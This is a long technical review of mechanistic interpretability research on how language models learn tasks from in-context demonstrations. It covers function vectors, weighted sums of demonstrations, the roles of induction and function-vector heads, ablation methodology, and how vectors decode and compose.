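The links between demonstrations mostly carry general information, such as the fact that the inputs are countries and the outputs are cities. Replacing the countries in earlier demonstrations with other countries did no harm, but replacing them with random words made the model more likely to copy words instead of naming a capital.

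On the tasks tested, which demonstrations the final token reads from doesn't depend on how closely their inputs resemble the query. Selection by resemblance would be similar to an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Bakalova and colleagues tested for it by replacing the activations that determine where the final token attends with activations from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points, with no consistent rise or fall.

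### When a demonstration fits two tasks

Suppose a prompt reads "cat → cat, sun → sun, DOG → dog, BIRD →". The first two pairs fit both copying and lowercasing, but the third fits only lowercasing. The answer should be "bird", and adding more pairs like "cat → cat" shouldn't change that.

Evidence of this kind adds up. On a Bayesian view, as Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, set out, the log odds of a stored concept are its prior log odds plus evidence that accumulates over the examples. Say copying starts out nine times as likely as lower case, and "DOG → dog" is 100 times as likely under lower case as under copying. The log odds for lower case are then

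$$\log\tfrac{1}{9} + 0 + 0 + \log 100 \approx -2.2 + 4.6 = 2.4,$$

or about 11 to 1 in favour. The ambiguous pairs contribute zero.

An ambiguous pair may do harm when demonstrations are combined as vectors. On its own, "cat → cat" looks like copying, so it could contribute a copying vector instead of nothing. In a sum with equal weights, copying would then have twice the weight of lower case.

Bakalova and colleagues created a real version of this problem using verbs like "put", whose past tense is the same as the present. With seven such verbs among ten demonstrations, the whole model still scored 95%. Keeping the demonstrations separate reduced accuracy to 56%, and the wrong answers were mostly copies of the query. Restoring links between neighbouring inputs and outputs raised accuracy to only 68%, while restoring a wider set of links, including some through the separators, raised it to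 90%.

These links could work by changing how the model represents the ambiguous demonstrations, so that "put → put" comes to represent the past tense, or by changing how it represents the clear ones. To test this, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the activations that the final token read from one kind of demonstration with activations from prompts whose demonstrations were all ambiguous or all clear. Accuracy changed little when they replaced the activations from the ambiguous demonstrations. When they replaced those from the clear ones, it fell from 90% to 2% with activations from all-ambiguous prompts and to 46% with activations from all-clear prompts.

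The 46% is the surprising figure. A clear pair like "buy → bought" is already a good demonstration, but it works much better if the model has processed it among ambiguous pairs. That context might make the pair attract more attention or contribute a stronger signal. This experiment couldn't distinguish the two because it replaced the activations responsible for both.

### A weighted sum of demonstrations

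The same group at Saarland University went on to separate them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied six Gemma-2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They computed a separate function vector $v$ for each prompt, whereas Todd and colleagues had averaged over many prompts. To find the contribution of demonstration $i$, they masked attention so that the final token could read only that demonstration and the query. The function-vector heads then produced a partial vector $v_i$. Finally they fitted the full vector as a weighted sum:

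$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i.$$

The weights $w_i$ can differ by position in the prompt, but all the prompts in a batch share them.

In Gemma-2 2B, the sum had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector, where 1 means the same direction. Mean $R^2$, the share of the variation in the real vectors that the fit accounts for, was at least 0.875. Wang and colleagues report in their conference slides that adding this reconstructed vector to zero-shot prompts recovered at least 97% of the real vector's accuracy. They took the best accuracy over a range of layers and scaling factors, so the comparison tests the vector's direction more than its length.

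The fit was worse with 20 demonstrations. In a preliminary check on two tasks and two Gemma models, cosine similarity ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 and $R^2$ from 0.69 to 0.90. The reconstructed vectors achieved 82% to 112% of the real vector's accuracy.

Some of this additivity comes from the design of attention. A head's output is always a weighted sum of its inputs, so if its attention never changed, the contributions would have to add up. But attention depends on the whole prompt, and hiding all but one demonstration could have changed it unpredictably. The finding that a single set of weights works across prompts is therefore not trivial, though it is less surprising than it first appears.

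Masking the final token also doesn't fully isolate a demonstration, because the model may already have adjusted its representation of "DOG → dog" in response to earlier pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with attention between demonstrations also cut, so that each partial vector came from a single pair and the query, and found that the weighted sum still fitted well.

In control tests, scrambling the coordinates of the partial vectors and randomly flipping their signs destroyed the fit, so the directions matter. But with partial vectors from other prompts for the same task, cosine similarity often stayed around 0.80 to 0.85 and $R^2$ around 0.70 to 0.80. Much of the vector is evidently common to the task, regardless of which pairs demonstrate it. The remaining gap may not come from the pairs either, because each partial vector also depends on the query, which changed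 in the swap too.

### How ambiguity changes the weights

Wang and colleagues used five ambiguous tasks, with roughly two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one. Besides the past tense, they included capitalisation with already capitalised words like "Jupiter", and French translation with words like "menu", which are the same in both languages. The other two tasks were converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones, where many characters are identical in both scripts, and translating into Japanese with words that are also valid Chinese.

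These are the fitted weights for past-tense prompts in Gemma-2 2B, with clear demonstrations in second and fourth place:

| | 1st | 2nd (clear) | 3rd | 4th (clear) | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations kept apart | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Normal processing | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When the demonstrations are kept separate, later ones tend to contribute more. In normal processing, the two clear demonstrations contribute the most and the last one contributes almost nothing. The exact values may be unreliable, because the rows for two other tasks in the same results contain five identical numbers, which looks like a copying error.

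Attention shifts in the same way. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them clear, the function-vector heads gave the clear ones 32% of their attention when the demonstrations were kept apart and 61% in normal processing. An ordinary task, naming the country a park is in, had no clearer demonstrations to select. On that task, normal processing spread attention more evenly, and the last demonstration's share fell from 10% to 7%, as the slides by Wang and colleagues show.

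Clear demonstrations already attract somewhat more attention before any comparison with their neighbours. The cause lies in their *keys*. In an attention head, the current token produces one vector, here called the *attention query* to distinguish it from the query in the prompt, and each token it can read has a key and a *value*. The better a key matches the attention query, the more of that token's value goes into the output:

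$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i\, \nu_i,$$

where $q$ is the attention query, $k_i$ a key and $\nu_i$ a value (leaving out a scaling constant). When Wang and colleagues gave ambiguous demonstrations the keys of clear ones, the preference for the clear ones disappeared and attention again depended mostly on position. Giving clear demonstrations ambiguous keys had a similar effect.

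### Attention routing against transmitted content

The attention queries and keys control *routing*, or how much the final token reads from each demonstration, while the values are the content it reads. Wang and colleagues ran each prompt both normally and with its parts kept apart, then paired the routing from each run with the content from each run to get four function vectors. They write the accuracy of each vector as $F(\text{routing}, \text{content})$, where each argument is 1 if it comes from the normal run and 0 if it comes from the run with the parts kept apart.

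The contribution of routing is its average effect with either kind of content:

$$\phi_{\text{routing}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big].$$

For example, suppose accuracy is 40% when neither routing nor content is normal, 60% when only routing is normal, 45% when only content is normal, and 70% when both are. Normal routing adds 20 points without normal content and 25 points with it, so routing contributes the average, $\tfrac{1}{2}(20 + 25) = 22.5$ points. Content contributes the other 7.5 points of the 30-point gain.

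They repeated this for every model and task, using three, five and ten demonstrations and two arrangements of each ambiguous prompt. They counted only contributions of at least 5 points.

| What contributed at least 5 points | Ordinary tasks | Ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Routing only | 25 | 93 |
| Content only | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 12 | 53 |
| Neither | 48 | 31 |
| Total settings | 90 | 180 |

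On ambiguous prompts, routing made a difference in 146 of 180 settings and content in 56. On ordinary tasks, most often neither made a difference. The effect of content varied a lot between models. Content contributed in 22 of the 30 ambiguous settings for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma but in only one of 30 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In some cases content made the vector worse, which the table lists as no contribution.

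So the clear demonstrations in Bakalova and colleagues' experiment probably contributed more mainly because they received more attention. In the earlier example, the model would give "DOG → dog" a larger weight without having to turn "cat → cat" into a demonstration of lower case.

The demonstrations guide most of this selection. Wang and colleagues computed the final token's attention query from prompts with either unrelated demonstrations or a different query word. On most ambiguous tasks, unrelated demonstrations did more damage than a different query word and shifted attention towards the ambiguous pairs. The exception was capitalisation, where the query word mattered more. In an exploratory test, demonstrations that repeated their inputs or reversed the task often produced an attention query that worked about as well as the original. The final token can apparently attend to the useful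 pairs without already encoding the exact mapping.

### Interchangeable signals or separate entries

If demonstrations provide evidence for a task the model knows, their contributions should add up. One demonstration can then be enough to produce a usable task representation. Gemma-2 2B named the right capital 80% of the time after a single country–capital pair. Further demonstrations would mostly repeat the same signal, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the benefit of adding more levels off.

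They also prove a result for a simplified one-layer model that must choose between two tasks. If the model performs better than chance, its best solution gives every clear pair for a task the same vector, and gives ambiguous pairs no attention when a clear one is present. This matches their experiments well. But because the proof assumes there are only two possible tasks, it shows how recognition can produce additive vectors without establishing whether a model with additive vectors must be using recognition.

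They don't, because a lookup table can be additive as well. Give each letter a code $c$, a vector of length one at right angles to the codes of all the other letters, and store the pairs a → q and b → f as

$$M = c_q c_a^\top + c_f c_b^\top.$$

Multiplying $M$ by $c_a$ gives $c_q$, and multiplying it by $c_b$ gives $c_f$. Each demonstration adds one term, as in a weighted sum of partial vectors, but each term is a different entry in the table. Wang and colleagues discuss simplified models of in-context learning that use a sum of this form to make predictions.

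Testing whether the parts are interchangeable would distinguish the two accounts. For capitals they largely are, since the final token can receive information from "Panama → Panama City" instead of "Georgia → Tbilisi" without any loss of accuracy. In a new permutation of the alphabet, replacing a → q with c → m should remove the answer for "a", even though both pairs belong to the same permutation. Neither group distinguishes between additive and interchangeable parts. The distinction is an inference from their results, and it makes the swaps better evidence for task recognition than the additive fit is.

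Like the earlier experiments, both studies used only mappings that the models could have learned from ordinary text. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* comes somewhat closer to an unfamiliar task, using abstract rules that apply to arbitrary tokens. Individual heads' contributions grew up to eightfold between one and ten demonstrations, and some patches worked between prompts with no tokens in common. But one would also expect these results if the demonstrations strengthened a general rule that the model already had.

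A fresh permutation of the letters would be a better test. One could remove the partial vector for a → q from the weighted sum, add the rest to a zero-shot prompt, and check whether accuracy drops more for "a" than for the other demonstrated letters.

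## The attention heads that write the vector, and what removing them costs

Todd and colleagues chose function-vector heads by how well their outputs restore a task. A model that has demonstrations in its prompt might still perform the task without those heads. Testing this requires ablating them in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

Olsson and colleagues had proposed a rival explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They argued that in-context learning comes mainly from induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Copying alone can't produce "small" as the opposite of "big" if "small" isn't in the prompt, but it could still be one step in a longer computation.

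### Ablating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they showed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each repeated token, they measured how much the head attended to the token that had followed its first occurrence. The function-vector score was Todd and colleagues' indirect effect, averaged over tasks.

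Yin and Steinhardt classed the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads or function-vector heads. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads rank about as high on the function-vector score. Ablating many induction heads would therefore also remove some function-vector heads. To separate the effects, they repeated each ablation but left the top 2% of the other kind intact.

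Researchers compared function-vector heads with induction heads by ablating 1% to 20% of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average over their task dataset. They measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks that they had not used to select the heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads. The two had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap widened as models got larger.

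Removing induction heads also lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but mostly because some induction heads were also function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Keeping the top induction heads made much less difference, and removing the other function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

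This is good evidence that models need function-vector heads for few-shot tasks, but the comparison with induction heads is a little unfair. Yin and Steinhardt chose the function-vector heads because they raise the probability of correct answers on tasks like these, and the induction heads because of how they attend to random tokens. Testing on separate tasks reduces the advantage this gives function-vector heads but probably doesn't eliminate it. The result also doesn't distinguish between the two accounts of the vector, since a model would need these heads whether they wrote a pointer or a whole mapping.

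### A second measure of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion largely because they measured something else. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the *token-loss difference*:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

Here $L_t$ is the model's loss at token $t$, which is lower when the model gives the actual token a higher probability. A positive difference means the model predicts better with more context.

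The order reverses on this measure in models above 345 million parameters, where ablating induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than ablating function-vector heads, though the gap shrank in larger models. That makes sense, because long documents often repeat names and phrases that an induction head can copy, while many few-shot tasks require a word that hasn't appeared yet.

The token-loss difference can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose an ablation raises $L_{50}$ from 3.0 to 3.4 and $L_{500}$ from 2.6 to 2.8. Both predictions are worse, but the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6. Olsson and colleagues explain in a similar way why ablating most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning.

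### How function-vector heads develop in training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points during training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end. Many of the heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. No induction head started out with a high function-vector score.

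Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism: the model learns simple copying, and some heads later switch to something more effective. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout. The second is that the heads that seem to switch do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because they start attending to other things too. Yin and Steinhardt object that function-vector heads without strong induction scores should then matter less, whereas removing them does a lot of damage. But they only excluded the top 2% of induction heads, and a head at the 95th percentile could easily do some of both.

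Another puzzle is that few-shot accuracy starts to rise at around step 1,000, long before function-vector heads appear. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may produce the early gains and function-vector heads the later ones. If so, the early gains did not depend on function-vector heads, even though the finished model's few-shot accuracy does.

Whether a model must learn induction first is a separate question. Yin and Steinhardt proposed testing it by removing induction heads during training. In a similar experiment, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model and ignored its loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. The model still read these tokens, which made up 31.7% of the data, but training no longer rewarded it for predicting them by copying.

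By the end, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached 80% on a measure of induction-like attention, compared with 12 in the normal model. But on 34 tasks that require more than copying, it scored 19.5% with five demonstrations, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When Şahin and colleagues excluded demonstrations that had the same answer as the query, it scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered for these tasks.

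So function-vector heads can form without many strong induction heads suddenly appearing first. A weaker form of the first conjecture could still be true, because the training reduced induction without eliminating it. Both models also performed poorly on many of the tasks, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind.

### Recognising the labels and choosing among them

Function-vector heads might not all do the same job. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue) divides the work of attention heads in classification prompts into recognising the set of possible labels and picking the correct one.

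A model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the final hidden state by that vector to get the token's *logit*, the score from which it computes a probability. The output vectors for a task's labels, such as "positive" and "negative", span what can be called the *label subspace* (Yang, Cho and Inoue call it the task subspace). Let $a$ be a head's output at the final token, $P$ the projection onto the label subspace, $Y$ the set of labels, $y^*$ the correct label, and $u_y$ the output vector for label $y$. The two scores are

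$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{1}{\lVert Pa \rVert} \cdot \frac{1}{|Y|-1} \sum_{y' \neq y^*} a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'}).$$

The recognition score measures how much of the head's output lies in the label subspace. The learning score measures how strongly that part favours the correct label over the others.

For example, take two labels whose output vectors have length one and are at right angles. A head that adds 3 to both logits has a recognition score of $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ and a learning score of 0. A head that adds 0.5 to the correct logit and subtracts 0.5 from the wrong one has a recognition score of about 0.7 and a learning score of about 1.4. Because the learning score is a ratio, a head can score highly on it while changing the logits very little.

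Yang, Cho and Inoue describe the effects geometrically. If the hidden state is an arrow and the label subspace is a tabletop, recognition heads tilt the arrow towards the table, and learning heads turn it across the table towards the correct label. When they added each group's outputs to a hidden state from an earlier layer, the recognition heads' outputs brought the state closer to the label subspace. The learning heads' outputs did not, but they widened the gap between the correct and wrong labels.

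The way they chose the heads partly guaranteed this result, so the ablations are more informative. When they removed the top three recognition heads in every layer, the hidden state no longer moved gradually towards the label subspace. Removing the top three learning heads collapsed the gap between the correct and wrong labels, while removing three random heads per layer had very little effect.

They also ablated the top 3% of each kind in six Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, using seven datasets and eight demonstrations. They measured accuracy and how often the model's answer was one of the labels, correct or not. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

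| Demonstrations | Recognition heads removed | Learning heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Answers that are labels fall from nearly 100% to about 20%; accuracy collapses | Accuracy falls by about 30%; answers that are labels fall by only about 10% |
| Letters of the input texts scrambled | Accuracy collapses | Little change |
| Labels replaced by digits | Little change | Accuracy falls, as with ordinary demonstrations |
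| Labels flipped | Accuracy falls close to zero | Accuracy rises |

Recognition heads and learning heads clearly have different functions, and recognition heads are more general. In prompts that combined naming capitals with giving antonyms, removing the recognition heads for one task damaged performance on the other, while removing the first task's learning heads hardly affected it.

But "task learning" in these experiments means choosing the right label within a known task, not acquiring a new mapping. The learning score is defined without reference to how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels, so one could compute it for a zero-shot prompt. A model can also know the tasks from pretraining, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. The learning heads attend mostly to the query, whereas the recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations.

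The order of events across the layers supports this reading. The correct label scores higher than the wrong ones after only a few layers, long before the labels as a group score higher than the rest of the vocabulary. Yang, Cho and Inoue argue that a model can learn a task before recognising it because "learning" and "recognising" both describe effects on logits, which can occur in either order.

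With digits as labels, the model has to learn which digit means "positive", but the learning heads may matter there only because they detect the query's sentiment. The result for flipped labels is harder to interpret, because Yang, Cho and Inoue don't specify which label counts as correct after the flip. If the flipped label is correct, the learning heads favoured the label's usual meaning, and removing them helped the model follow the demonstrations. If the original label is correct, the heads were following the demonstrations, which would be evidence of learning. The paper's explanation, that flipping invalidates the mapping these heads capture, fits the first reading better.

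### Heads that matter but make a poor vector

Yang, Cho and Inoue then built a vector from each group of heads using Todd and colleagues' method and added it halfway through the model on zero-shot prompts. Vectors from recognition heads raised accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations, while vectors from learning heads helped much less. But in the two Qwen models, both kinds of vector worked about equally well. Yang, Cho and Inoue attribute this to the models' better zero-shot accuracy, which left less room for the recognition heads' vectors to improve it.

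They explain the general difference by saying that zero-shot performance is poor mainly because the model fails to recognise the labels. Averaging the heads' outputs probably also contributes to the difference. A learning head pushes towards "positive" for a good review and "negative" for a bad one, and these pushes largely cancel in the average, so what is left can't indicate the right label for a new review. Heads can therefore be necessary for a task even if their average output isn't enough to trigger it. A method that looks for heads by patching in averages, as Todd and colleagues' does, is likely to miss such heads.

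When the task was to write positive or negative film reviews, a language model rated reviews produced with vectors from learning heads higher than those produced with vectors from recognition heads. Yang, Cho and Inoue found the heads for this open-ended task using only the output vectors for the words "positive" and "negative". The higher ratings therefore show that these heads can affect a text's tone and quality, but not that they carry a newly learned rule.

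### What an ablation result depends on

In the same experiments, removing induction heads did almost as much damage as removing recognition heads, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. The results differ at least partly because the two papers define induction heads differently. Yang, Cho and Inoue counted a head as an induction head if, at the end of a real few-shot prompt, it attended strongly to the labels in the demonstrations. A function-vector head that collects task information from those labels could easily meet this definition. Unlike Yin and Steinhardt, they also didn't exclude function-vector heads from the induction heads they removed.

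Removing a head can also understate its contribution because other components may compensate for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation for individual heads in models of various sizes and families, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer can increase the effect of another. A large loss of accuracy is therefore more informative than a small one, but the value that replaced the head's output may cause part of that loss.

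The choice of average matters particularly for function vectors. Todd and colleagues make an antonym vector by adding up heads' average outputs over antonym prompts, so replacing a head's output with its average over those prompts would leave the antonym signal in place. An average over many tasks would mostly erase that signal. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that does the least damage, found by training. Such constants greatly reduce the measured loss compared with zeros or averages, so some of the usual damage comes from feeding the model a misleading value. Yin and Steinhardt checked their results with zeros and with the outputs of other heads chosen at random, and their main finding held.

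Heads can also work against each other. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026, University of Hong Kong) studied three small Pythia models on rules such as "answer A if the two digits add up to more than 7, otherwise B". Wang shortlisted heads mainly by how much their effect on the answer depended on the demonstrations' labels, then tested each with an intervention. Some, the "writers", supported the correct answer, and others, the "cancellers", suppressed it. Replacing the cancellers' outputs with zeros raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type.

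In one of these combinations, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both changed almost nothing. Ablating only the whole group would have made these heads seem unimportant. The effect of removing the writers also depended on what replaced their outputs. Zeros lowered accuracy in every case, but averages lowered it for one type of rule and raised it for the other. The models were not very good at these tasks even before ablation. The smallest one scored 54.6% on one type of rule, with only two possible answers.

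The cancellers don't have a fixed role either. When Wang tested one group of them on other tasks, it supported correct antonyms but still suppressed correct capital cities. An ablation can therefore show that a model needs certain heads for the tasks tested, but those heads may be useless or even harmful on other tasks.

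## What information the vector holds

Ablation shows which heads a model needs for a task, but not what information those heads write. To examine that information, Todd and colleagues treated each GPT-J function vector as if it were the model's last hidden state, converted it into token probabilities, and listed the most probable tokens for each task.

| Task | Most probable tokens |
|---|---|
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
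| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed, answered |
| Country's capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Capitalisation | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| English to French | fragments such as "masc" and "embr", and garbled symbols |

For most tasks, the decoded tokens are outputs of the right type. They can't be answers to a particular query, because the vector is an average over many prompts. The antonym tokens, however, suggest reversal more than a class of outputs, since almost any word is the opposite of something. The French tokens are nonsense, even though their vector makes GPT-J translate. Hendel and colleagues decoded task vectors in the same way and sometimes found words that describe the task.

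A function vector often contains information about the type of output, and in principle that could be all it contains. If a vector only made city names more likely, the query "France" might be enough for the model to pick Paris.

### Rebuilding a vector from its top words

To test this, Todd and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from its decoded words. They took the distribution $Q_t$ that the vector $v_t$ decodes to, kept only the $k$ most probable tokens, and searched for a new vector that decodes to the same thing:

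$$\hat{v}_{tk} = \arg\min_v \mathrm{CE}(Q_{tk}, D(v)).$$

Here $D(v)$ is the distribution that $v$ decodes to, and the cross-entropy CE is lowest when the two distributions match. The rebuilt vector was then added to zero-shot prompts in place of the original.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
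| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country's capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

A poor match doesn't explain the low scores in the middle column, because the search matched the top 100 tokens almost perfectly. GPT-J averages 5.5% on these six tasks without any vector, so the antonym vector rebuilt from 100 tokens had almost no effect. The vector therefore doesn't generally work by promoting its top words, though promoting the right type of word evidently helps a good deal with capitals and plurals.

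Matching all 50,000 tokens brought the antonym score back to 39.6%. But a hidden state in GPT-J has just 4,096 numbers, so 50,000 exact probabilities would determine its direction almost completely, whatever it encoded. The result therefore doesn't show that the vector is just a long list of words. The useful information could lie in tiny differences between the probabilities of tokens that the model would never output. The matches weren't exact, which may be why several scores stayed well below the original. The capitals vector did worse with all the tokens than with 100, but both scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 15 and 19 points.

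The test also doesn't show that the vector lacks input-output pairs. Decoding interprets the vector in the last layer's format, and a table of pairs meant for the middle layers might not be readable in that format. For a permutation of the alphabet, a pointer and a complete table might both decode to a list of letters.

Later work found vectors that are even less readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Vectors that gave over 90% accuracy on plurals, past tenses and Spanish translation decoded to fragments such as "aday" and "oman". On average, at most 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct outputs for its task.

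Nadaf presents this as a replication of Todd and colleagues' result, but for plurals and past tenses it looks more like a conflict. The results probably differ partly because Nadaf built the vectors differently, subtracting the average hidden state without demonstrations from the average with them. These vectors also worked best in early layers, far from the layer whose representation format the decoding assumes. And Nadaf counted only outputs from word lists with 60 to 95 pairs per task, so a correct plural that wasn't on the list counted as a miss. The task of naming a word's first letter was an exception, since its vector decoded mostly to single characters in Llama, though not to the right ones for particular words. Vectors built from selected heads therefore often decode to a readable output type, but a vector can work even if it doesn't.

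### Adding and subtracting tasks

Todd and colleagues also looked for structure in how the vectors relate to each other. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". Copying the first item gives "Italy", and naming its capital gives "Rome". The same operations on the last item give "France" and "Paris". Suppose that each function vector is the sum of a part $p$ for the position in the list and a part $o$ for the operation. Then three of the vectors determine the fourth:

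$$
\begin{aligned}
v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}
&= (p_{\text{last}} + o_{\text{copy}}) + (p_{\text{first}} + o_{\text{capital}}) - (p_{\text{first}} + o_{\text{copy}}) \\
&= p_{\text{last}} + o_{\text{capital}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram. The composed vector uses no demonstrations of the combined task. Todd and colleagues compared it with a vector extracted from such demonstrations, and with prompting GPT-J with ten demonstrations. This time they scored the model on every query, including those it got wrong with demonstrations.

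| Task on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalise first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

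For capitals, GPT-J was almost twice as accurate with the composed vector as with ten demonstrations of the task itself. A plausible reason is that GPT-J infers the combined task poorly from lists of countries, but infers the three simpler tasks better, so they yield cleaner vectors.

Composition failed most clearly for French, where the composed vector did worse than the extracted one and far worse than demonstrations. Composed vectors also scored low on plurals and past tenses, but the extracted vectors did just as badly, so addition didn't cause the low scores. One possibility is that some tasks need more than one vector. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when the model has separate mechanisms for selecting a word and for transforming it.

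Success on even some of these tasks is hard to reconcile with a flat list of stored tasks. If the model numbered 1,024 tasks arbitrarily, task 300 plus task 17 minus task 42 would be task 275, which would have no reason to be the right combination. If the model instead stored 4 ways of selecting an item and 256 operations, choosing one of each would take 2 + 8 = 10 bits, the same as choosing among 1,024 tasks, but either part of the index could be changed while keeping the other. Such an index could also point to combinations that never appeared together in training. The vector would still be a pointer, since the composed vector leads to "Paris" only because the weights already link France to Paris.

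Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, tried something similar with models that read images as well as text. They prepared vectors for four relations between objects in a picture: above, below, left of and right of. They then tested diagonal relations such as "above left", for which they had prepared no vector. The model saw one example, say a ball $y_1$ above and to the left of a cup $x_1$, and the probability that each base vector gave to the correct object became its weight:

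$$w_t = \frac{P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_{t'})}, \qquad v_{\text{composite}} = \sum_t w_t v_t.$$

With this weighted sum, the model Qwen3-VL found the right object in a new picture 45.1% of the time, compared with 28.7% when it had four demonstrations in its prompt.

This is weaker evidence about demonstrations than it seems. In a test of the four base relations with new objects, the extracted vectors scored only 23.3%, while vectors that Fu and colleagues had trained further on correct answers scored 72.2%. The sums that reached 45.1% therefore almost certainly used the trained vectors, which show what later layers can use but not what demonstrations encode. The test is also fairly easy. If each picture has one object in each diagonal direction, as the description suggests, a vector for "above" alone narrows the choice to two. Qwen3-VL had also surely seen "upper left"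 in training, so the diagonal relations were unfamiliar only in that nobody had made vectors for them.

### Demonstrations against instructions

If a function vector held only the abstract task, it shouldn't depend on how the prompt presents that task. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt →" should produce the same vector as a list of countries with their capitals.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended Todd and colleagues' method to instructions to test whether they produce the same task representation as demonstrations. They had a large model write instructions for about 50 tasks and kept the five that worked best for each. To score the heads, they replaced the instruction with unhelpful text, such as a Wikipedia passage or an instruction for another task. Todd and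 colleagues had shuffled the demonstrations instead.

Instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but they mostly come from different attention heads than demonstration vectors do. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt use partly overlapping mechanisms but don't lead to a common task representation, at least as measured by function vectors.

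The overlap that Davidson and colleagues found is small, but it is about ten times what chance would produce. The larger models have 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average. The scoring method may also have reduced the overlap. Shuffled demonstrations still show the format of an answer, while a passage from Wikipedia doesn't, so a head that mainly supplies the format could score high in the instruction test and low in the demonstration test.

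Different heads could also write the same information. Davidson and colleagues therefore added both vectors at once, which usually gave higher accuracy than either vector alone, as expected if each held information the other lacked. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well for some models and tests. Some of the gain therefore came from a stronger intervention, though they leave open how much.

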